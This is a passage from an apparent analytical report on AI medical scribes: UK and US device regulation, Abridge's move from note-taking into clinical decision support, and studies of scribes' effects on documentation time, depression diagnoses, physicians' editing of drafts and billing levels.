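These figures come mostly from suppliers' public statements, so they may miss some registered products. Some of the 118 products were not available to UK users, and the count does not show how many patients each one recorded. Even so, nine out of 118 is so low that the market cannot have been following the official rule. A doctor trying to follow NHS England's instructions would have struggled to find out which products complied.

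NHS England responded by setting up a registry of suppliers. Applicants had to show Class I registration and evidence that they monitored their products after sale, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. Suppliers certified themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Since July 2026, suppliers have needed to show MHRA registration only "as applicable". Hospitals may still insist on device status when they buy, as techUK points out, but many suppliers have no legal reason to provide it.

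In England in 2025, most products openly marketed as scribes showed no sign of complying with the line between administrative and clinical scribes. The MHRA later made much of that conduct lawful, or confirmed that it already was, but did not establish whether the summaries were safe.

### The American rule

In the United States, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: software for the administrative support of a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for serving as electronic patient records, and for transferring, storing, converting or displaying certain data. A scribe that only drafts notes fits most naturally under administrative support or patient records.

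The FDA regulates software functions one at a time, so a single scribe can have some functions that are devices and some that are not. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, labeling, claims or functionality that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even low-risk software under the FDA's oversight.

Congress also exempted some clinical decision support, which is where the American rule departs most from the British one. Software has to meet four criteria:

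- Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from other sensing equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, which covers patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Tools that advise patients generally remain devices.
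- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

In the UK, a scribe with the panel that displayed "consider gastrointestinal bleeding" is a device under Example 6. In the US it may not be, if it also shows the line in the transcript about ibuprofen and the medical reference behind the suggestion. The panel is clinical AI in both countries, so the American exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the recommendation, not on whether the software does administrative or clinical work.

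This distinction is sensible because a suggestion is easier to reject when its reasons are attached, but it has the same weakness as the MHRA's reliance on review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion, which concerns what the software is "intended" to enable. A doctor with eight minutes per patient may never read the reasons, and the software would still meet the criterion.

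On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the criteria. According to Covington, critics had argued that the old version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back innovation. The most concrete change concerns software that gives a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as falling outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, meaning the software may still be a device in law but the agency chooses not to act.

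Lawyers disagree about how large a change this was. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the overall framework is intact. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift, partly because it also counts the FDA's revised guidance on wellness products and its withdrawal, a day later, of a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software. For scribes, "incremental" seems the better word, because the criteria that matter are the four in the statute.

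The FDA's process also drew criticism. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency issued the guidance without first seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes that are more than minor. Commissioner Makary announced the change publicly and said its purpose was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Anyone can still comment afterward, but objectors had less chance to influence the guidance.

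By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and the Congressional Research Service could identify none that used generative AI. An American scribe that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses is therefore very likely relying on the exemption or on the FDA's restraint in enforcing its rules. That makes the exemption valuable to companies such as Abridge, which has expanded from note-taking into clinical decision support.

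### What happens when a scribe changes

The MHRA tells manufacturers to reconsider whether device law applies "with every change of their product". This is the right instruction for added functions, but it relies on manufacturers to follow it. The MHRA also says its guidance does not cover how to deal with products that are not devices.

Bristows points out that the MHRA can say what it expects of scribe makers but has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, and the makers of such software may have no regulatory duty to manage its risks. A company that adds a diagnostic feature and fails to reassess whether its product is a device has broken the law, but the MHRA may not find out unless a customer or competitor complains. The Australian regulator's review of leading scribes suggests that such failures are common.

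The MHRA accepts that a scribe built on a language model may act outside its intended purpose, with or without prompting from the user. In NHS England's example, a doctor who types instructions about a note's style or content, as many scribes allow, might unintentionally get prompts to take clinical action or feedback on their own performance. The MHRA treats unintended output like misuse, so a scribe that occasionally produces an unrequested diagnosis can still count as administrative in law.

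The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against this, and Bristows suggests two possible consequences for those that don't. The agency could treat a failure to limit the software as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device. Or the failure could breach DCB0129, a clinical safety standard for suppliers, and the company could lose its NHS customers. The first rests on a lawyer's reading that the MHRA has not adopted. The second has a firmer basis, because NHS England applies its safety standards to all digital products, including non-devices, but it only affects companies that sell to the NHS.

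Much of the remaining work falls on hospitals. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to health service leaders sent on the day of the new guidance, NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to have a process for reviewing any change in functionality that could alter a product's status. They say boards should also consider automation bias and have contracts that let them monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model.

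The same letter tells hospitals to buy scribes that can connect to the electronic patient record, and predicts that scribes will later create discharge summaries and order medicines or tests. Example 8 is a device because it orders tests without a clinician's confirmation. NHS England and the MHRA evidently expect products to approach the line, and they are counting on each hospital to notice when one crosses it. A large teaching hospital may have the staff to do that, but a small general practice seems less likely to.

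The MHRA knew about these difficulties before it published. Its AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators test current rules on real products, listed the scope of intended purpose among challenges that were "critical and unresolved", according to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. One participant was TORTUS, an ambient scribe whose maker had declared it a Class I device. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how a product's functions, its connections to other systems and its use in practice can change its classification. In June 2026, the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* recommended updating the guidance on intended purpose to account for AI.

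### Judging by purpose or by effect

Regulators and suppliers defend the test mainly as proportionate and clear. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA call it "risk-proportionate", and Bristows says the earlier uncertainty had delayed the adoption of AI in the NHS. A test based on effects would also be difficult to apply. Nobody knows a scribe's effects until doctors have used it, and those effects may differ between a hurried emergency department and a quiet clinic, so a company could not tell before launch which rules applied to its product.

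techUK adds that it makes no sense to impose identical requirements on a scribe and on an algorithm that reads diagnostic images. This overstates what the old position required. NHS England asked summarizing scribes for Class I status at minimum, which a manufacturer can declare without outside certification, whereas software that provides a direct diagnosis needs an approved body to certify it.

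The Royal College of Physicians argues most strongly that the purpose test leaves a summary's effects on care unexamined. The clinician's review cannot fill this gap completely. BMJ Group reports experts' concern about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing. If a patient's quiet remark about painkillers is lost at that stage, it will be missing from both the transcript and the summary, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

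The objection identifies a real gap, but device status as the UK applied it in 2025 would have filled only part of it. Class I registration would have obliged manufacturers to watch for problems and report serious incidents. It would not have required anyone to compare the treatment of similar patients whose doctors did and did not use a scribe, and manufacturers cannot report omissions that nobody notices. The Royal College of Physicians also asks for continued oversight, a proper evaluation of benefits and systems to detect harm. Health services could do all three even if the products were not classed as devices.

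The UK may move in that direction. On September 10, 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), and the government will respond later. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the commission wants staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new AI tools, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The commission's remit extends beyond medical devices to clinical practice and how organizations govern their tools. If the government applies continuous monitoring that broadly, the monitoring would cover the scribes that the MHRA has just placed outside device regulation.

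## Abridge: from note-taking to clinical decision support

American device law exempts some clinical decision support, so a hospital's own approval process is often the main check on an AI scribe that starts to give clinical advice. Abridge, founded in 2018, is a good test of that check because its product has kept gaining functions. Hospitals first bought its software to draft notes, but by August 2026 the company was offering every clinician at more than 300 American health systems answers to treatment questions about individual patients.

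### From notes to advice

The University of Kansas Health System adopted the scribe in March 2023. Its chief medical information officer, Gregory Ator, said in Abridge's announcement that the scribe addressed "excessive time spent on documentation". Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit health system, made the scribe available at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices in August 2024. Kaiser Permanente (2024) described a tool that summarized conversations to reduce administrative work, which made it administrative AI by almost any definition. Patients had to consent, and clinicians had to review each note before it entered the record.

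Abridge next began drafting orders. On June 18, 2025, it announced a pilot with Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use (Abridge, 2025). Medications discussed during a visit appeared in Epic afterward, ready for the doctor to order. Abridge later added laboratory tests, imaging, referrals and immunizations, according to its *Product Pulse*. The software interprets what the clinician said and matches it to the hospital's catalog of orders. If a doctor says "we'll do a blood count", the software only has to record a decision. But if the doctor says "let's get some blood work", it has to work out which tests the doctor means, and a tired doctor could easily sign a plausible wrong guess.

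Abridge announced its largest step, embedded decision support, before releasing it. On March 9, 2026, *From Ambient AI to Clinician-Directed Intelligence* (Troup and Asawa, 2026) introduced a way to edit notes with written instructions and called embedded decision support "the next major step". Matt Troup, a physician assistant, leads Abridge's clinical strategy, and Chaitanya Asawa heads its AI engineering for decision support. Decision support became available to all customers at the end of March, though the company dates its launch to April.

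Decision support appears in a panel beside the note, where the clinician picks a suggested question or writes one. Troup's examples in Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands clinical decision support solution with UpToDate partnership* include whether to adjust the dose of a medication and which antibiotic to prescribe, given the conversation the doctor has just had. The answers draw on UpToDate, a reference work that doctors have used for decades, and the software tailors them to the patient using the transcript and draft note. Abridge has since added material from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals.

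At a New York event on June 11, Abridge presented software that gives clinicians summaries to read before a visit, suggestions of topics to discuss during it, and billing codes and orders to review afterward (Abridge, 2026). The company described this as a move from "passive documentation to active, in-the-moment support". The suggestions were a change from April, when the clinician mostly asked the questions. Abridge also plans to point out patients who might suit a clinical trial, in partnership with the drugmaker Eli Lilly (Abridge, 2026).

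Care Signals, which Abridge built with Kaiser Permanente, shows how a billing function can also support clinical decisions. It collects a patient's possible conditions from insurers' files and the health record, lists them before the visit, and tracks whether the doctor has discussed each one during it. According to Becker's ASC's *What's new with Kaiser Permanente*, it also cues the physician when an assessment and plan is missing. Abridge's *Care Signals* page presents the product as a way to document patients for risk adjustment, which pays health plans more for sicker patients. Although the purpose is payment, telling a doctor that chronic kidney disease has not yet been discussed is also a clinical prompt.

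On August 17, Abridge (2026) announced that health systems could extend decision support to all their clinicians, including those who had never used the scribe. In a blog post the same day, however, the company wrote that access would "soon be available". Late that month it added medical calculators that fill in their own inputs from the conversation, notes and test results. Abridge's *Now in Practice* (2026) describes the aim as keeping a decision in the moment "when it can still change what happens next", so the company intends the software to influence decisions.

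### The company's figures

All the uptake figures come from Abridge or its customers. In the August release, the company reported more than 300 health systems had adopted decision support since April. It also said more than half of eligible Abridge clinicians used it each month, and queries per clinician had tripled in two months. Robert Bart, a chief medical information officer at the Pennsylvania health system UPMC, said more than 60% of its Abridge users had adopted the feature "largely through self-discovery", with no additional training or campaign.

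The first figure probably means less than it seems. Abridge already had more than 300 customers in June and had made the feature available to all of them, so "adopted" may mean only that a health system has access. The figures on use are more informative, but Abridge does not define "eligible", and a monthly count normally includes anyone who used a feature once. It also gives no starting point for the tripling, which could be from one question a week to three. Still, clinicians can ignore the panel, so growth on this scale suggests many of them find it useful.

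Abridge presents the adoption without training in Bart's figure as a sign of good design, and for a note-taker it might be. But training is where clinicians would learn when a tool that answers questions about treatment is likely to be wrong.

### How the scribe's approval carried over

In the August release, Abridge said that decision support relies on the same security review, data governance and EHR integration as documentation. It called extending the feature "a change to an approved deployment" rather than a new product for the hospital to evaluate. Matt Kull, chief information and digital officer at Inova Health, said Inova could turn it on for the full care team "without standing up another integration or another governance review". He called the original purchase "a platform decision, not a documentation purchase".

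Inova's approval of decision support probably rested at least partly on its earlier approval of the scribe. Kull's reason was that the feature runs on infrastructure Inova had already vetted, and Abridge points to the reviews behind its documentation product. Kull may, however, have meant only that Inova had reviewed decision support earlier and was now adding users.

Reusing an approval can save a governance committee time. In an article on its testing methods, Abridge notes that committees that used to review two or three AI models a year now sometimes see hundreds a month. Repeating an identical security audit would waste time that a committee could spend on something riskier. But whether an approval should carry over depends on what each check examined.

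A security review covers matters such as how the supplier encrypts recordings and who can open them. These change little when the supplier adds a panel to the same software. The technical connection to the health record also carries over, although new functions may need wider permissions.

Data governance carries over only in part. *What a Clinician-Builder at Abridge Actually Builds* (Nedoszytko, 2026) explains that decision support used the patient conversation at launch but could not access the full electronic record. The company prioritized that access after users asked for it, and by August the panel could answer questions from the patient's chart. A hospital that approved the April version had approved a product that used much less information about each patient. The wider access may well make the answers better, but a data committee should know about it.

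Hospitals' experience with the scribe does not establish that Abridge's clinical advice is valid, because they judged the scribe by different standards. In Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* (2025), Poon, the chief health information officer, said Duke Health ran a small safety pilot and then tried two scribes with 160 clinicians. Duke planned to study burnout, satisfaction, staff retention and productivity. WashU Medicine and BJC Health, which have extended Abridge to about 4,000 clinicians, looked at documentation time and at physicians' and patients' experience, according to Abridge (2026). These measures suit a scribe, but they cannot show whether advice about an antibiotic is correct.

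The clinician's review is also a weaker safeguard for advice than for notes. Doctors can compare a note with what they heard the patient say. But a doctor who asks which antibiotic to prescribe is often unsure, and can check the answer only by reading the sources.

The scribe's mistakes matter more as well, because the panel relies on the transcript. Abridge acknowledges that transcription errors "propagate through the whole pipeline". Suppose the software missed the patient's remark about ibuprofen in the consultation about tiredness. The doctor might remember it and correct the note at the end of the day, but by then the panel would already have answered a question about the anemia without that information.

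Abridge did test the new function separately. *How We Evaluate Clinical Decision Support for Enterprise Readiness* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scoring guides, which physicians wrote after reviewing real consultations with patients' identities removed. Testers also entered harmful requests and tried to get around clinical judgment. Abridge used a further set of over 1,000 cases to check for dangerous errors, such as wrong drugs and missed critical diagnoses, and the system scored 99.5%. The company then released the feature to a small group of clinicians, followed by whole departments, and kept the ability to withdraw it.

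A hospital could reasonably rely on some of this work, which goes well beyond anything a scribe pilot provides. But Abridge designed and ran the tests, and a score of 99.5% still leaves about five possible safety problems per 1,000 cases. The company attributes most of these to limitations in the source material, which a doctor reading the answer might not notice. The score also does not measure the error rate in ordinary practice, where clinicians may ask quite different questions.

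An accurate answer may still not suit the patient. In an example Abridge gives from its trial matching, the software matched an emergency patient with a bleeding scalp wound to a trial of methods for assessing bleeding. The company calls the match correct on paper but wrong in practice.

The effect on clinicians' decisions is the hardest thing to approve in advance. Abridge distinguishes the quality of an answer from diagnostic quality, which depends on what the clinician does with the answer, and says it needs to measure both. In April, however, Troup told Fierce Healthcare that the company was tracking the number and type of queries, and that a study of how the feature changes practice was still planned. Outside researchers may run independent trials, since Abridge says it gives technical support to those who want to.

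Duke has a process that would suit this problem. Its oversight group for "algorithm-based clinical decision support" asks teams to explain how they will evaluate a tool, and then to show that it is making an impact before they can keep using it. Applying that rule to the panel would require evidence that Duke's scribe pilot did not provide. Poon is enthusiastic about the panel and compared it to an English butler in an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians*, but the interview does not cover whether Duke put the panel through this process.

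### The case for expanding this way

Abridge and its customers can point out that the expansion was public from the start and that the answers cite sources a doctor can open, which many general chatbots don't reliably offer. The panel is also separate from the note, so the doctor decides whether any of its advice reaches the record or the patient.

They also argue that clinicians will use AI for these questions anyway. Abridge cites an American Medical Association survey in which nearly 40% of clinicians reported using AI to summarize research and standards of care. Some enter patient information into tools that their hospital has never examined. Health technology companies call this "shadow AI", and Abridge markets its panel as the approved alternative.

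Deaconess Health System offers some support for this. Its chief health informatics officer, Amanda Bohleber, said in the August release that behavioral health clinicians had been the most wary of AI tools because they handle sensitive information. With the evidence inside the chart, she said, they no longer wonder whether a question is safe to ask and "just ask it". This is a gain for privacy, but clinicians who trust a tool with sensitive information may also become less careful about its answers.

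The argument about chatbots is persuasive as a reason to offer an approved tool, but it does not justify skipping a clinical review, because a hospital can review the panel before offering it. The survey counts all use of AI for these purposes, approved or not, so it does not show how many clinicians use unapproved chatbots or how many would give them up. Without the panel, some of its users would have looked up the same question in UpToDate.

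### Function creep or an openly moved line?

Abridge openly changed its product's purpose. It announced the change beforehand and gave reasons, and its executives described a change in kind. In TechTarget's *Abridge dives deeper into clinical decision support with NEJM, AMA*, Troup contrasted "solely being able to generate a note" with helping clinicians through all the tasks of a visit. Buyers also had some warning. Poon said in January 2025 that Abridge's roadmap was one reason Duke preferred it, and Duke was already interested in uses beyond notes. Koops's definition of function creep requires that people fail to recognize the change, and anyone following the company would have recognized this one.

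But hospitals, not Abridge, decide what they permit. To change its rule openly, a hospital has to decide that the note-taker may now advise on treatment, and then tell its staff. Danny Lee, chief medical informatics officer at Johns Hopkins Community Physicians, said of the panel, "This didn't feel like a new tool to roll out." Clinicians adopted it almost at once because it appeared inside a platform they already trusted. Lee meant this as praise, but that familiarity is also how people come to mistake a move from taking notes to advising on treatment for a small extension. Where a hospital relied on its approval of the scribe and never reviewed the advice, "function creep" is a fair description, despite the press releases.

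Troup's defense of the expansion has a similar weakness. Troup told Fierce Healthcare that Abridge has "earned the right" to put decision support in every clinician's hands because health systems "trust us to protect what's shared in that room". That is trust in the company's confidentiality, which doesn't show that its advice about antibiotics, for example, is good.

Patients are the least likely to have noticed the move from note-taking to decision support. In 2024, Kaiser Permanente patients agreed to a tool that summarized their conversations. Kaiser has since adopted decision support, so the same kind of recording can now shape advice about their treatment. Abridge's August release does not mention whether hospitals should ask patients for consent again.

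### Other scribe suppliers

Several competitors have also moved from note-taking toward decision support. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which more than 100,000 clinicians use, also drafts notes from conversations. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that it would add UpToDate and other references, along with decision support from partner companies. By March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026), Sentara Health was connecting Dragon Copilot to Regard's software to help clinicians identify relevant diagnoses during the visit.

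Heidi, an Australian supplier, launched a research tool called Heidi Evidence in February 2026 and described the launch as part of its evolution from a scribe into a "comprehensive AI Care Partner" (Heidi, 2026). In October it released Heidi II, which carries out tasks as well as documenting them (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*). In November, Ambience Healthcare released tools for hospital rounds and for judging whether patients are ready to go home (Pennic, 2026, *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index*).

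Not every launch moves toward clinical decision support. In August, Suki launched a dictation tool, which *Suki launches AI dictation tool with EHR integration capabilities* (Hughes, 2026) describes as transcribing medical jargon accurately. Companies are also approaching the line from the clinical side. OpenEvidence, which began as a medical search engine for clinicians, has added billing codes and prescriptions.

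Abridge's move into decision support is therefore common, but how a hospital's approval of a scribe carries over to the new function depends on how the supplier sells it. Microsoft's customers buy partners' apps through a marketplace, so a hospital has an obvious occasion to review each one. Heidi Evidence has its own name and works without the scribe, so a hospital could approve one and refuse the other. However, Heidi also offers Evidence free to individual clinicians, so a doctor can start using it without any decision by the hospital.

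## What AI scribes change in notes, bills and treatment

Abridge built its decision support to influence treatment. A scribe that only writes notes isn't designed to do that, but it may still change care, which would be decision influence. Doctors might listen or think differently when software does the writing, and later clinicians and insurers act on what is in the record. Researchers have studied scribes closely since 2023, but mostly to learn whether they save doctors time. Few have looked at what doctors diagnose or prescribe when they use them.

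### Time and workload

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) was a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use a rival product called Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while the 1.7% saving with DAX was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores for burnout and workload tended to improve with both products. Physicians also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average answers of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale.

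Random assignment made the trial a good opportunity to test whether scribes change care, but the researchers measured time and collected survey answers. They did not compare the groups' diagnoses, tests, prescriptions or referrals.

In April 2026, JAMA published a much larger study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. If a software update slowed both groups equally, for instance, the effect would cancel out.

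For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a 10% reduction, and about 13 fewer minutes in the health record overall, a 3% reduction. They also saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Adopters who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time, but only 32% used it that often.

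Documentation time fell more than total time, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved minutes reading records, answering messages or following up test results, which would be good for patients. But the gap is under three minutes, which is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, and the researchers did not track how clinicians used the time. Their data came from the health record's activity logs, which cover minutes, visit numbers and billing levels. Neither this study nor the randomized trial measured clinical decisions.

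### More symptoms in the notes, fewer depression codes

Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, compared what doctors decided. They expected doctors with AI scribes to record more psychiatric symptoms and therefore act on more of them.

The researchers drew a random sample of 5,076 AI-scribed notes from annual check-ups at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts in the year ending February 2025. They assembled three comparison groups of about the same size: visits with a remote human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and unscribed visits from the year before. They matched the groups on patients' age, sex, race and history of depressive disorder. The four groups contained 20,302 notes in total.

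Every patient had also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. About 5% of each group scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, so the groups seem to have been similarly depressed on the day.

To measure the symptoms in each note, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, score it from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (extremely severe) in six areas of mental functioning, such as negative emotion, thinking and arousal. AI-scribed notes had the highest average score in all six. For negative emotion, they averaged 2.05, compared with 1.79 for notes by human scribes and 1.57 for notes doctors wrote without a scribe in the same period.

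Length alone doesn't explain this, because human scribes wrote the longest notes, averaging about 16,300 characters, compared with 13,600 for AI-scribed notes and 7,900 for unscribed notes. But one language model may give higher scores to phrasing that another produces. The differences are also small, since any score from 1 to 3 counts as mild.

Castro and colleagues then counted the visits that led to a psychiatric intervention, which they defined as at least one of a depression diagnosis code, an antidepressant prescription or a behavioral health referral.

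| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression code at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Antidepressant prescription | 5% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Behavioral health referral | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Any of the three | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Depression code in the previous two years | 17% | 20% | 20% | 19% |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of an intervention were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Visits with a human scribe showed no such difference (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11). The raw difference was about three fewer interventions per 100 visits with an AI scribe.

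### Why the visits might differ

Most of the gap is in diagnosis codes rather than treatment. AI-scribed visits had 157 fewer depression codes, 42 fewer antidepressant prescriptions and one more referral than unscribed visits in the same period. The differences in prescriptions and referrals were not statistically significant. The study is therefore reasonably good evidence that doctors with AI scribes recorded fewer depression diagnoses, but weak evidence that they treated depression less.

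The codes may be missing for a harmless reason. A doctor who types the assessment may also add "depression, stable" to the day's diagnoses. If an AI draft already describes the patient's mood, the doctor may see no need to add the code, and the patient's care could be the same.

The clinicians who took up scribes may also have differed from those who did not. Castro and colleagues had no data on individual clinicians, so they could not tell whether adopters were already less inclined to diagnose depression. The previous year's figures show how often doctors in these health systems intervened overall, but not how often the later adopters did. In four of the five health systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, eligible clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and people who choose a new tool are rarely typical. Following the same doctors before and after adoption would solve much of this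 problem.

Visits with a scribe may also have differed in kind from visits without one. Castro and colleagues identified AI-scribed visits by the record of the patient's consent, so a patient who refused would not be in that group. Patients who want to talk about low mood may be more likely to refuse, and doctors may leave the scribe off for sensitive conversations. In a Stanford emergency department study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians decided visit by visit whether to use the software.

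The similar questionnaire scores make a large difference of this kind less likely. Despite the matching, though, fewer patients in the AI-scribed group had a depression code from the previous two years. An earlier code was by far the best predictor of an intervention, multiplying the odds by about 21. The researchers adjusted for earlier codes, so this imbalance cannot by itself account for the result, but it suggests that the groups also differed in ways nobody recorded.

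The most worrying explanation is that doctors become less active when software writes for them. Castro and colleagues compare this to pilots whose skills declined after autopilot arrived. The explanation fits the Royal College of Physicians' view that documentation is part of clinical reasoning. But doctors who had human scribes write for them intervened as often as doctors who wrote their own notes. Castro and colleagues suggest that attentiveness may depend on the kind of scribe, but this is a guess because they did not measure attention.

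Fewer interventions may not mean worse care. The average PHQ-9 score was only 1.2 out of 27, and most of these patients were not depressed. A doctor who listened without typing might have recognized ordinary stress and rightly left it alone. The study did not follow patients afterward, so it cannot show whether anyone who needed help went without it.

The result undermines the researchers' hypothesis that fuller notes lead to more care, but it doesn't establish that scribes cause undertreatment. Castro and colleagues call for prospective studies, though they fear that scribes are spreading too fast for randomized trials. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) health system, 70% of doctors had adopted scribes by 2026, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), so doctors without them are becoming harder to find and less typical.

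### How much doctors edit the drafts

Regulators rely on clinicians to review AI-written notes, so it matters how much doctors change them. The most detailed figures come from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), which linked Abridge's usage data to health-record data for 1,868 physicians in one academic network. Physicians kept the AI-written note in about 29% of sessions. When they used AI text, they left around 83% of it unmodified.

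Physicians were evidently willing to discard drafts, which suggests they were using judgment, although some may simply have been trying out the software. They changed little of the drafts they accepted. As they gained experience, they kept more notes and accepted a larger share of the text.

Aslim and colleagues attribute this trend to physicians learning how to structure a conversation so that the software produces a better note. Automation bias would produce the same trend, as doctors who have seen hundreds of acceptable drafts stop reading closely. Aslim and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as "deepening reliance". Telling these explanations apart would require comparing signed notes with the recordings, which they did not do.

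Before the doctor sees a draft, Abridge's software checks it for claims that the transcript does not support. In the company's internal tests, it caught 97% of them. The check does not protect against omissions, and Abridge's speech recognition missed about 3% of medical terms in internal tests.

A study led by the Veterans Health Administration, which NEJM Clinician summarizes, compared notes that 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. On the evidence so far, people still write better notes, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter*. But the clinicians in the simulation worked from recordings and had no patients waiting, so they probably wrote better notes than a tired doctor would at the end of the day.

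### Higher bills

Scribes have a clearer effect on billing. American insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5, which depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Each service also earns relative value units (RVUs), the points that health systems use to measure physicians' output and often to set their pay. A short, simple visit earns 1.30 units for the physician's work, and a long, complex one earns 2.80.

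A UCSF study in JAMA Network Open compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not, across nearly 1.2 million visits. Adopters gained 1.81 more relative value units a week, a 5.8% increase worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Their visits rose 2.8%, so roughly half the gain came from more units per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims.

A. Jay Holmgren, the lead researcher, said it was still unclear whether clinicians were providing more services or coding the same ones differently. The adopters had volunteered to use the scribes, and all worked at a single health system.

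Aslim and colleagues found a much larger increase, about 35 work RVUs per physician per month, or 21%. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Even if every extra appointment had earned 2.80 RVUs and three existing visits had moved from 1.30 to 2.80, this would add only about 21 RVUs. The rest must come from other billed services, such as procedures, or from imprecision in the estimates. If physicians did perform more procedures, the scribe changed treatment as well as paperwork, but the paper does not break the gain down enough to tell.

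Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* contains the most widely discussed figures, and the weakest. Trilliant, an analytics company, chose six large health systems that had announced AI scribes and examined their bills from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits at the two highest billing levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80% by 2024.

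Trilliant did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes, and scribes became common only toward the end of the period. New rules in 2021 also based a visit's level on the doctor's decisions or time, with less emphasis on documenting the history and examination. Trilliant's earlier research found a similar trend nationally, with the share of established patients' visits at level 4 in physicians' offices rising from 38.5% in 2018 to 45% in 2023. Scribes may well have led the six systems to bill more, but this analysis cannot separate their effect from other changes.

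Estimates of the extra revenue from AI scribes vary by source. Rotenstein and colleagues calculated $167 per clinician per month, and the UCSF figure comes to about $254. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, reported in October 2026 that one health system had gained $1,004 per provider per month (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). A result from one system, especially a successful one, is weak evidence of what a typical buyer should expect.

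Some buyers have changed their minds about what a scribe is for. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, Mac Boyter of the research firm KLAS described a chief medical information officer who first called scribes "magic" for bringing joy back to medicine, but now wants "coding uplift" and features that order prescriptions and follow-up tests. A hospital that bought a scribe to relieve its doctors may end up choosing features, and judging the notes, by the revenue they bring in.

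### From billing code to diagnosis

A visit's billing level matters little to the next doctor because it describes how much work the visit took. Diagnosis codes, however, go on the insurance claim and also stay in the patient's record, where other clinicians read them as statements about the patient's health.

BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes software that reads the clinical note and suggests further diagnoses, which a clinician or professional coder can add to the claim. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the example of a hospital that admits a patient for a stroke and also records kidney disease. The second diagnosis raises the payment, but it may be correct and useful. A doctor who sees it will probably avoid some painkillers and adjust some doses.

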